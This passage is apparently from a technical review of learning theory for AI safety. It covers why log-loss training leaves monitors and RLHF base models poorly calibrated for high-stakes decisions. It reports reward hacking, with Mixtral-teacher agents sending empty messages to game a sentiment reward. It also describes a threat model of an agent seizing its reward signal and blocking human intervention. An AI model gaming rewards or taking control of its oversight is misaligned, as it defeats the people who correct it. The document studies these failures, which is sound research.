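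For decision losses up to C, the square root must be multiplied by C. With a 100-bit model, this term falls to 1 after about 410,000 requests if C = 100 and after about 50 trillion if C = 1,000,000.

Comparing two models is quicker, but decision loss is still noisy. In the two-model example, the difference in average decision loss reaches two standard errors only after about 1,200 requests. About six of these are harmful requests in context B, and they provide all the evidence against model 1. Log loss typically strongly favours model 1 well before then.

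Decision-focused learning applies this idea by training a forecaster to reduce the loss of the decisions based on its forecasts. The result depends on the stakes used in training. A monitor trained with C = 100 would favour model 2, which is the wrong choice for a user with C = 2.5.

Loss-calibrated inference sounds similar but addresses a different problem, the error introduced by approximating the posterior (the learner's updated weights over models). Practitioners use approximations because exact Bayesian updating often takes too much computation. An approximation that is accurate overall may still be poor where the decision depends on it. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) describes the core idea as choosing the approximation that maximises expected utility while staying reasonably close to the posterior.

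*Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) starts from the principle that the exact posterior is sufficient for optimal decisions, and its method treats that posterior as the ideal. In the two-model example, the exact posterior is easy to compute and is itself the problem. Loss calibration would therefore have nothing to correct, and the operator would keep allowing requests in context B.

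### Tempered posteriors

Tempering makes a learner update more cautiously. It raises each model's probability for the data to a power η, called the learning rate, so that the model's weight becomes proportional to

w(ν) · ν(x)^η

Ordinary Bayesian updating has η = 1, and with η = 0 the learner never updates.

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give an example where this helps. They fitted polynomials of degree up to 50 to data whose true curve was flat. Half the points had random noise around the curve and the other half lay exactly on it, at (0, 0), but the models assumed equal noise everywhere. Ordinary Bayesian updating gave more weight to complicated curves and predicted badly in squared error, even though half the points had no noise. SafeBayes, an algorithm that learns η from the data, set it to about 0.4 in one run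 with 100 points and predicted well.

The ordinary mixture had lower log loss than the best single model. A mixture of curves that all pass close to (0, 0) but spread out elsewhere can have a predictive distribution that is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, which no single model in the class can have. This improves log loss, but the average of the curves is a poor estimate of the true one. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayes is fine when the goal is low log loss, and that SafeBayes is meant for related tasks such as predicting with low squared error.

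Tempering does not help when the learner converges to a model that is bad for the decision. With η = 0.1, the operator in the two-model example would start allowing requests in context B after about 590 requests instead of 59. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows more generally that if tempered and ordinary posteriors converge, they converge to the same models, even under misspecification. According to *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026), McLatchie and colleagues also found that tempering leaves predictions unchanged in large samples.

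SafeBayes would probably not slow the change much. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that it chooses a small η only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, and here the posterior concentrates quickly on model 1.

### Guarantees over sets of environments

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed mainly by Vanessa Kosoy, replaces exact models with *laws*. A law restricts what can happen and leaves the rest open. The learner judges a policy by its highest expected loss in any environment that the law allows, and its regret under the law is

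worst-case loss of the policy − lowest worst-case loss of any policy

Suppose the monitor's law only places the risk in context B between 0.5% and 5%. The expected loss from allowing a request could then be as high as 5, so the operator blocks and never loses more than 1. This works without an exact model, but the interval must still contain the true risk. If that risk is 0.5%, blocking is too cautious, because allowing would have lost only 0.5 on average.

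*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains how performance guarantees can extend to patterns that no model or law in the class fully describes. Suppose outcome 1 adds a loss of 3, outcome 0 adds none, and one of two actions always adds 1 more than the other. A flawed policy takes the worse action as long as the outcome is 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1) and 0 everywhere else. After the first deviation, it always takes the better action.

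Models with finitely many states assign this pattern a vanishing probability, so the flawed policy can have low regret for every model in a class of such models. If the pattern does occur, the policy incurs an extra loss of 1 in every round.

We now add a law that the outcome is 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and unrestricted elsewhere. A policy that always takes the better action loses at most 2 per round on average. The flawed policy can lose 2.82, because the square-free pattern satisfies the law. Its regret is therefore 0.82 per round, so a learner with low regret under this law can't have the flaw, even though the law describes only part of the pattern.

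Kosoy proved that learners can achieve low regret for classes of laws with finitely many states, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is irreversible.

The guarantee is also weak when outcomes are favourable. If every outcome is 0, a policy that always takes the worse action loses only 1 per round, which is less than the worst case of 2 under the law, so low regret doesn't rule it out. One proposed remedy is to add laws that limit the average loss from everything the learner has not modelled. But a limit over a fixed number of rounds can fail in an environment with ever longer runs of bad outcomes, and a limit over the agent's whole lifetime could take much of that lifetime to test.

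## From next-step log loss to whole sequences of actions

Most of the bounds so far assume that the operator's actions have no effect on later data. This assumption fails for an agent that works through a task step by step, because each action changes the situation in which it takes the next one. It also fails for a language model writing text, because each token (a word or piece of a word) becomes part of the input for the next.

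Imitation learning trains such an agent on recordings of a demonstrator, who can be a person or another program. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded step as a separate problem of forecasting the demonstrator's action from the situation. The imitator then acts by drawing each action from its forecast. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in a task. Decision regret is now the imitator's expected loss over a whole task minus the demonstrator's.

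### Compounding errors

Suppose the imitator takes a wrong action with probability 0.001 in each situation the demonstrator gets into. The recordings contain only those situations. One wrong action can lead to a situation that no recording shows, such as the car being halfway off the road, and training does not limit the error rate there. In the worst case, the imitator gets every later step wrong too.

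Let each wrong step add a loss of 1. If the steps were separate decisions, the average loss would be 0.1 for a task of 100 steps and 1 for a task of 1,000. If the first mistake ruins everything after it, the averages are 4.9 and 368. In general, the first mistake falls on any given step with probability at most ε, the error rate, and ruins at most H steps, so

regret ≤ εH²

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound of this kind, and a three-state environment shows that it can't be improved in general. They proposed training over several rounds of interaction instead. In DAgger, a later algorithm of this type, the imitator acts and the demonstrator then gives the actions it would have taken in the situations the imitator reached. If a single mistake adds at most μ to the total loss once the demonstrator takes over again, regret grows like μH.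 This method requires the demonstrator to be available throughout training.

### Log loss over a whole task

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning with log loss can avoid the dependence on the horizon altogether. Before this result, the quadratic bound had long seemed to show that recordings alone were not enough for long tasks.

The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of the actions in it and the environment's probabilities for what followed each action. The environment's part is the same for the demonstrator and every imitator, so it cancels when we compare them. The excess log losses of the individual steps therefore add up to the KL divergence between two distributions over whole runs:

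D = KL(demonstrator's runs‖imitator's runs) = Σₕ E[KL(pₕ‖qₕ)]

Here pₕ and qₕ are the demonstrator's and the imitator's action probabilities at step h, and the average is over situations that the demonstrator reaches.

Now suppose the demonstrator is deterministic, so that it always takes the same action in the same situation. Let ρ be the probability that the imitator, when in control, departs from the demonstrator's choices at least once during the task. Until the first departure, the imitator sees only situations that the demonstrator could have reached. We can therefore calculate ρ from the demonstrator's own runs. The imitator's chance of copying a given run is the product of its probabilities for the actions in that run, and the average of these products is 1 − ρ. Since log loss is the negative logarithm of the product, D is at least −ln(1 − ρ), which gives

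ρ ≤ 1 − e^(−D) ≤ D

An imitator that never departs from the expert's actions has no regret, and one that departs loses at most R more than the expert, where R is the range of the loss over the whole task. Regret is therefore at most R · D, where D is the excess log loss per task in nats. If D is 0.01, regret is at most 1% of R, whether the task has ten steps or 10,000.

This short version fails if the imitator gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does, because D is then infinite. Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over runs, which is never above 2. Let Π be a finite class of policies that contains the demonstrator, and let the imitator be the one with the lowest log loss on n recorded runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. Regret is at most 4R times this distance, and their final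 bound is

regret ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

With 2^100 policies and δ = 1%, about 60,000 recordings guarantee a regret below 0.01R.

This result is consistent with the older one. The usual analysis first bounds the average error rate per step by roughly ln|Π|/n and then multiplies by RH. Either part of this argument can be tight, but not both at once, because the error rate is that high only when the mistakes cluster in a few runs, and the factor H is needed only when they are spread out, one to a run. Counting the runs that contain any mistake avoids assuming both worst cases at once.

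Regret can still depend on the horizon H through R or Π. If every step can add a loss of up to 1, then R = H and regret grows in proportion to H. If the class also has separate parameters for each step, ln|Π| grows with H too, and regret grows with H². Most imitators in practice use one network for all steps, so the dependence through R is more common. High stakes also increase R, as they did for the monitor. If one wrong action in a task can cause a loss of 1,000,000, it takes about 600 million recordings to guarantee a regret of at most 1.

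Demonstrators who choose at random are harder to copy. The leading term of the bound becomes

√(6σ² · squared Hellinger distance)

where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices change the expected outcome. It is never more than the variance of the demonstrator's total reward. Regret now falls like 1/√n instead of 1/n. With losses at every step, the worst case requires a number of recordings proportional to H², even if the learner may question the demonstrator during training.

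### Does the horizon matter in practice?

Foster and colleagues tested imitation on four tasks, giving the imitator the same network architecture as the demonstrator so that the policy class contained the demonstrator's policy. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards to keep R constant. Regret stayed roughly flat in the walking task and fell slightly in Beamrider, perhaps because longer runs contain more data.

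In the third task, a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and regret rose with the horizon. Regret also rose slightly in a simple driving task. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator, which has to be more complex when the task is longer. The norms of its weights, a rough measure of complexity, grew with the horizon, much more for brackets than for driving. That is consistent with the theorem, but longer sequences still made imitation harder in the bracket task, which was the closest to language modelling.

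In one training run on the walking task, log loss on held-out recordings closely tracked the imitator's reward. Among imitators trained with squared error instead, some with nearly the same held-out error earned quite different rewards.

### Imitators that cannot match the demonstrator

Realizability is a strong assumption when a small model has to copy a large one, or when a model has to copy all the text on the internet. Suppose each prompt has exactly one correct response, H tokens long, and one prompt in 1,000 is of an odd kind. The class contains two models:

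- Model A is always right on normal prompts. On odd prompts it gives each correct token a probability of only 1/10.
- Model B is always right on odd prompts. On normal prompts it gets everything right except the last token, a yes or no, which it guesses.

Model A is the better choice for correct responses, because it fails on 0.1% of prompts while model B fails on about 50%. Model B's excess log loss is ln 2 on normal prompts, which averages 0.69 nats per response at any length. Model A's averages 0.0023 · H nats, where H is the response length in tokens, because every token of an odd response adds 2.3 nats. Model B therefore has the lower log loss once responses are longer than about 300 tokens.

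Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure this kind of failure by an approximation factor F. Write h² for the squared Hellinger distance between a model's distribution over whole sequences and the true one. A learner has approximation factor F if

h²(learned model) ≤ F · (lowest h² in the class) + statistical error

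where the statistical error vanishes as the data grow. In the example, h² is about 0.002 for model A and 0.585 for model B, so at 301 tokens F is already about 290. With responses of just over 3,000 tokens, one odd prompt in 10,000 is enough to cause the same mistake, and F is about 2,900.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that ordinary log-loss training has a factor of at most about H · ln(W)/δ. Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, and W is the largest factor by which any model in the class can understate an action's probability (10 for model A). Without a limit on W, no finite factor is possible. They remove the dependence on δ by training on several parts of the data and using a more robust method to choose among the resulting models. If the demonstrator's probabilities are available, as when a large model is used to train a smaller one, mixing them into the imitator's forecasts during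 training replaces ln W with a much milder term.

None of this removes the dependence on H. When the objective is a sum of per-token losses, a learner can fit step h without considering what the demonstrator does later, at least if the class has separate parameters for each step. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a class in which early choices have to be consistent with later ones, and any learner that fits each step this way has a factor at least proportional to H. More data would not help, because this remains true even if the learner knows the demonstrator's exact probabilities up to the current step. However, the best model in their construction has an h² of only 2^-H, so even H times that is negligible. It is still open whether every next-token objective must also fail when the misspecification is large enough to matter, though the two-model example shows that log loss can.

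With unlimited computation, the factor can be a constant. The method, the ρ-estimator, compares models in pairs on whole sequences. If x is the ratio of the probabilities that a model and its rival give to a sequence, that sequence counts

τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1)/(√(1/x) + 1)

against the model. This number is always between −1 and 1. The learner picks the model whose worst comparison is best. In the example, an odd prompt counts at most 1 against model A, however long the response, and a normal prompt counts 0.17 in its favour. Model A therefore wins at every length. For large classes, the search over pairs of models makes the method impractical.

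Rohatgi and colleagues studied what practical algorithms can achieve for models that turn a fixed list of features into token probabilities. Log-loss training is fast for these models. But under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, or even to certain functions that grow more slowly than every power of H. A factor of √H might still be possible. If there are only two tokens, learning blocks of K tokens at a time reduces the factor to about H/K. The running time is polynomial for a fixed K but rises steeply as K grows.

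### Coverage

Model B was the wrong choice for someone who takes the first response. Suppose a user draws ten responses to each prompt and can reliably recognise a correct one. Model B now fails on a normal prompt only if all ten responses are wrong, which happens once in 1,024 times. Its failure rate drops to 0.098%, slightly below model A's. Model A's rate stays at 0.1% because it almost never produces the right response to an odd prompt.

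This procedure is best-of-N sampling. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show that its success depends on how rarely a model badly understates the probability of a good response. Let π be the distribution of good responses and q the model. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = P(π(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N), for a prompt x and a response y drawn from π

Despite the name, a lower coverage profile is better. Model A's is 0.001 for any realistic N, while Model B's is 0.999 up to N = 2 and zero after that. Chen and colleagues prove that when the number of draws is proportional to N, the shortfall of best-of-N sampling is of the same order as Cov_N. They focus on this procedure partly because earlier studies found that it indicates how well a model will do after reinforcement learning.

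KL divergence is the average of ln(π/q), while the coverage profile is the probability that this quantity is at least ln N. A limit on the average gives a weak limit on the probability:

Cov_N ≤ KL/(ln N − 1), for N above e

A model with an excess log loss of 0.01 nats per token has a total excess of 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Getting the bound down to 10% would then take e^101 draws, or about 7 × 10^43.

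The main theorem avoids this problem by bounding coverage directly. Assume that the class contains the true distribution, and let M(α) be the number of models it takes to approximate every model in the class to within α in log probability. For the model with the lowest log loss on n examples, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constants,

Cov_N ≤ (1/ln N) · min over ε of [ln M(ε)/n + ε] + [ln M(c ln N) + ln(1/δ)]/n

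where c is a small constant. The first term depends on the class in fine detail, but it shrinks as N grows. The second ignores differences between models smaller than a factor of N^c. For a finite class, neither M can exceed the number of models, so sequence length matters only if longer sequences call for a larger class. KL divergence has no such protection. Chen and colleagues give a class with a single parameter in which any learner that picks a model from the class can have, with probability at least one quarter, a KL divergence of H/(4n) or more.

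The proof relies on log loss penalizing large underestimates of probability. If a model understates the probability of a training response by a factor of N, its log loss on that response is ln N higher than the true distribution's. To still have the lowest log loss overall, the model would have to outperform the true distribution on other responses by enough to offset this, and no model can outperform it by much. The model with the lowest log loss therefore can't make such errors often.

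The theorem covers the model that fits the data best, but not the training procedure used to find it. Chen and colleagues show that with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, coverage can get worse in proportion to H. Rescaling each update by the size of the gradient removes this dependence on H for the class of models they study.

In experiments on a graph reasoning task, KL divergence improved steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage was the better predictor of whether at least one of N responses was correct, and selecting among saved versions of the model by tournament gave a better model than selecting the one with the lowest KL divergence. When the researchers lengthened the sequences, the final KL divergence grew in proportion but coverage barely changed. Outside such experiments, researchers usually can't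 measure either quantity, because both depend on the true probabilities.

Coverage also weights every failure equally. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 calls for a special response, and the training data contain 1,000 examples. There is a 90% chance that the special response never appears in the data, and the best-fitting model may then give it zero probability. In that case the excess log loss is infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.0001. Such a small value is reassuring if missing the special response is about as bad as any other wrong answer. But if the special response is the refusal of a dangerous request, and missing it carries a loss of 1,000,000, the average loss is 100 per prompt.

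### Several correct answers

A mathematical problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in wording or method. Log-loss training rewards a model for matching how often the demonstrator gives each solution, but a user needs only one correct solution. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where we know little about these frequencies and assume only that the rule for which answers are correct belongs to a small class.

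Log loss can then fail with just two candidate rules. Under the first, only the answer 0 is correct, while the second also allows 1. Suppose the first rule is true, so every demonstration is a 0. If the model may use any distribution over the answers that a rule allows, it can fit these examples perfectly under the second rule too. It may then answer 1 on a new question, since this does not change its log loss on the training data.

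We could instead require each model to spread its probability evenly over the answers its rule accepts. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers, of which 101 are correct. A rival rule accepts 100 answers, only one of which is correct, and the demonstrator always happens to give that one. The model based on the true rule gives each demonstration a probability of 1/101, and the model based on the rival rule gives it 1/100. Minimizing log loss therefore selects the rival model, which is wrong 99% of the time, and more demonstrations widen the gap in total log loss.

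Joshi and colleagues construct a different learner that needs a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, regardless of how many answers are possible or correct. If the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, a variant has an error rate of at most about 1.5 times the demonstrator's. When the class of demonstrators is small, minimizing log loss also works well, and the error falls like 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

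### Answering and abstaining

A language model can also decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's best answer is correct with probability p, answering has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), so it should answer when

p > k/(k + 1)

The threshold is 50% when k = 1 and 90% when k = 9. Training on log loss can produce an estimate of p, but the log loss includes neither k nor the monitor's stakes.

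Sampling text from the model's forecasts does not apply such a threshold either. If a model has no information about someone's birthday but the context shows that a date comes next, the best forecast under log loss spreads the probability over all the days of the year. A sample from that forecast is a specific date that is almost certainly wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that errors of this kind follow from fitting the distribution of text, even if the training data contain no errors. They turn the model into a classifier of true and false statements. Let there be V valid statements and E plausible false ones. The classifier calls a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and its error rate, r, comes from a test in which half the statements are valid training text and half are random falsehoods. Then

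share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2r − V/E − δ

The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the true distribution gives them. It is a form of calibration error, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after log-loss training. For birthdays, V/E is about 2/364, since each person has one true date, one valid "I don't know" and 364 false dates. If r is 10% and δ is negligible, at least 19% of the generated statements are false.

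When facts follow no pattern, we can estimate how often a model will get them wrong from the share it has seen only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would have a very poor log loss.

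Later stages of training can teach a model either to abstain or to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the case k = 0, in which the threshold is zero and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

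Some tests do penalise guessing. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, takes points off for wrong answers but not for abstentions. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. On an earlier leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to the small model MiniCPM5-1B, and the next lowest was 12%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. (In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models now have lower overall scores.)

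Which rate is better depends on k. Suppose two models are each asked 1,000 questions. One answers 640 correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, giving 216 wrong answers. The other answers 600 correctly and guesses wrongly on 5% of the rest, giving 20. The first is better only for users to whom a wrong answer does less than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty, which would remove the incentive to guess however low the model's confidence. But models trained to do well on a benchmark with a fixed penalty would still learn a single confidence threshold, and someone asking about a drug dose needs a higher threshold than someone doing a crossword.

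## Optimising against a learned predictor

The imitators in the last section act by sampling from their own forecasts, so if they give an action a probability of one in a million, they take it about once in a million times. Developers usually then train a language model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more likely. If the reward for a rare response is mistakenly high, this training can make that response common.

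A common safeguard is to keep the new policy close to the base model, which developers trained with log loss to imitate human text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents this as part of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy maximises

expected reward − β · KL(policy‖base)

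The divergence covers whole responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this objective is a reweighted base model:

policy(x) ∝ base(x) · exp(reward(x)/β)

With β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. A response that the base model never gives stays impossible, whatever its reward. The penalty also preserves variety. Without it, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring responses, even if the reward model were perfect.

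Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models that practice differs when the reward comes from checking answers. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that several groups have argued for dropping the penalty when training models to reason. Its method keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the base model in the formula with a recent version of the policy.

### The two directions of KL divergence

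Suppose the people we trust would take some catastrophic action with probability p, which is one in a billion. If the base model gives it probability b, its excess log loss is

KL(trusted‖base) = p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

The first term is negligible because p is so small, which leaves about −ln(1 − b). If log-loss training limits this to 0.1 nats, b can be as high as 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%.

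For safety we want a limit on the divergence from the policy to the trusted people. If the policy takes the action with probability r, then

KL(policy‖trusted) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

Now the logarithm of the large ratio r/p has weight r instead of p. Since ln(1/p) is 20.7, the divergence is about 20.7r + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). A divergence of 0.1 gives r = 0.7%, and a divergence of 10 gives r = 52%.

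In practice, the penalty uses the base model instead of the trusted people. The last column of the table shows what a policy can do within the limit when the base model gives the action a probability of 9.5%.

| Limit (nats) | Base model, limit on KL(trusted‖base) | Policy, limit on KL(policy‖trusted) | Policy, limit on KL(policy‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.7% | 25% |
| 1 | 63% | 5.9% | 68% |
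| 10 | 99.995% | 52% | 100% |

Even a policy that always takes the action is only 2.35 nats from this base model, but it is 20.7 nats from the trusted people. Even with the right direction, the average loss can be large when the stakes are high. If the action causes a loss of 1,000,000, taking it with a probability of about 0.7% gives an average loss of about 6,800.

*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that recordings of the trusted people let us estimate only the first direction. To estimate the second, we need to know how likely those people would be to take the policy's actions, including actions that no recording contains.

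Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that, for any ε > 0, the policy and the trusted people can both be within ε of the base model in KL divergence while KL(policy‖trusted) is infinite. In their example, the trusted people never take a certain action, while the base model and the policy each take it with probability ε/2.

Replacing the base model during training has the same problem. Suppose the original base model gives the action a probability of one in a billion. With a limit of 0.2 nats, a policy can raise this to 1.3%. If developers instead allow 0.1 nats, make the resulting policy the new base model, and then allow another 0.1 nats, the probability can reach 6.9%.

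Limits on other distances can be worse. A limit of 0.05 on total variation distance would let a policy take the catastrophic action 5% of the time, even if the base model were a perfect copy of the trusted people. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise expected utility become more likely. If the utility function is flawed, these may be the actions to avoid.

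### Little constraint after a new event

The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues' paper concerns an idealised base model, the simplicity-weighted Bayes mixture over all computable processes. Trusted people take the first actions, the mixture learns to predict those actions, and a policy then chooses the later ones. The policy has a utility function U with values between 0 and 1, such as its rescaled total reward.

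An event is unprecedented if it has not yet happened in the agent's history. As before, K is the length in bits of the shortest program for something, and ξ(x) is the mixture's probability for the history so far. When an unprecedented event E occurs, then for any v below the highest achievable utility, some policy has an expected utility above v and satisfies

KL(policy‖base) ≤ Δ · ln 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(x)) + d

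The constant d accounts for the planning code. The divergence is the total over all the policy's later actions, for the observations that make it largest. We calculate the expected utility from the mixture's own predictions of the world. We can choose v freely, so we can often make the product in the third term a simple number.

The proof builds a second program from any program in the mixture. The new program makes the same predictions as the original until E happens, then searches for a policy with utility above v and predicts that policy's actions. The extra code takes at most Δ bits, so the new program's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

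Both programs gave the same probabilities to everything before E, so past data cannot change the ratio of their weights. If we do this for every program, the new programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the mixture's weight. The mixture therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability the policy gives it. This is dominance again, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

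Suppose Δ is 100 bits and the new programs hold exactly 2^(−100) of the weight. If the trusted people stayed in control and behaved normally after E, the mixture's error would add about 8 × 10^(−31) nats to its log loss. The policy that exploits the same error adds at most 69.3 nats. Log-loss training therefore does almost nothing to remove an error that an optimiser can easily exploit.

A real planning program might take far more than 100 bits. At 10,000 bits the bound is 6,931 nats, much more than the whole budget for a short conversation in the experiment below. But the bound does not grow with the number of actions, so over a million actions it averages only 0.007 nats per action. The theorem is therefore most worrying for long-running agents, especially if their developers limit the divergence per action. A policy can also imitate the base model, without adding any divergence, until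 a suitable event occurs.

The theorem shows only that a high-utility policy exists within the limit. The utility function U determines whether that policy is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that can get the most reward by taking control of its own reward signal and preventing people from intervening.

### Why more data helps so slowly

Training the base model on more data does not in itself make a larger limit safe, because the bound does not depend on the amount of data. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so K(E) is larger for those that remain.

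Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses a trivial event, the agent's history reaching a certain length T. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions (10^(10^10) takes hardly more code than 10^10), so there is always a simple T ahead. That T may be very far off, but an agent in a varied world is likely to meet other simple new events sooner. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

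A safer base model would have to assign less probability to actions it can't rule out. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an uncomputable agent that leaves simple new events to a mentor.

### The Mixtral experiment

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this effect in a real language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base version of Mixtral-8x7B played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment model rated the reply. Mixtral was also the base model for the divergence limit.

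Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune, because the agent either ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy or never learned anything. The researchers instead designed a policy network that takes a total budget for the conversation as an input and stays within it. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

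The agents with 20 nats learned to send empty messages. The student answered the teacher's empty messages with empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Short exchanges also left room for more replies, and the agents switched from double to single line spacing to fit in even more. They used most of their nats in the first few messages. Once the transcript contained several empty messages, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern used almost no more nats. The agents with 10 nats used most of them on the same strategy but could not always keep it going.

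GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%. It rated the 10-nat agent's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's in 82%.

The researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same limit on total divergence, which halved the limit per token. Empty messages were still about as frequent with a total limit of 10 nats, and became more frequent with 20. A low average divergence per token is therefore little reassurance if the total is large enough to allow a switch to a bad strategy.

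An agent that always does something people do in only one conversation in 22,000 is 10 nats from those people. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how often teachers in Mixtral's training data keep saying nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you," but they think it implausible that teachers do so in even one real conversation in 22,000. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the data while staying within 10 nats of the base model.

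The experiment tests only part of the theory. Silence is a simple strategy and probably the best one for this reward, but Cohen and colleagues say that its simplicity does not result from its being the best, so the experiment does not test their claim that near-optimal strategies have short descriptions. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayes mixture. Cohen and colleagues consider both Mixtral and the reinforcement learning too weak to show the predicted failure in full, and the agents taught badly but did nothing catastrophic.

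A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested applying the penalty to summaries of the text as well as to its tokens, but said the idea would need testing. A summary of these conversations would presumably mention that the teacher never speaks.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The problem so far has been an inaccurate base model, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the reward alone can make a KL penalty fail. They write the learned reward as the true utility plus an error, and ask how often the error is extremely large when responses come from the base model.

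A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. If a policy makes errors above 1,000 happen 1% of the time instead of once in a billion, the expected reward rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is about 0.15 nats. If the policy instead makes errors above 1,000,000 happen once in 100,000 times, the reward rises by about the same amount, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. Going further into the tail can make the divergence arbitrarily small for the same gain in reward.

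With a light tail, this strategy doesn't get cheaper. If the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t), both versions cost about 10 nats.

When a reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the base model. If true utility is light-tailed, its expected value must approach the base model's level as the divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of unlimited reward and no real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart", after the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their result alone does not imply that the policy is worse than the base model. But if harms are also heavy-tailed, the same construction gives policies with tiny divergence and arbitrarily large expected harm.

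The outcome is much better if the error has a light tail and is independent of true utility. If utility also has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues found little evidence of heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores from the Starling reward model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

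Earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues had nevertheless found that optimising too hard against a reward model lowers true performance. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the model's errors depend on the quality of the response, so the responses with the largest errors tend to be bad. If so, neither their theorem for light tails nor the KL penalty alone can explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

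### Tests and alternatives since 2025

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the effect by deliberately making a reward heavy-tailed. They took scores from a small reward model, raised them to a power of up to 10 while keeping their signs, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the results. This transformation preserves the ranking of responses but exaggerates extreme scores. They used a stronger reward model, held out from training, as the measure of true quality.

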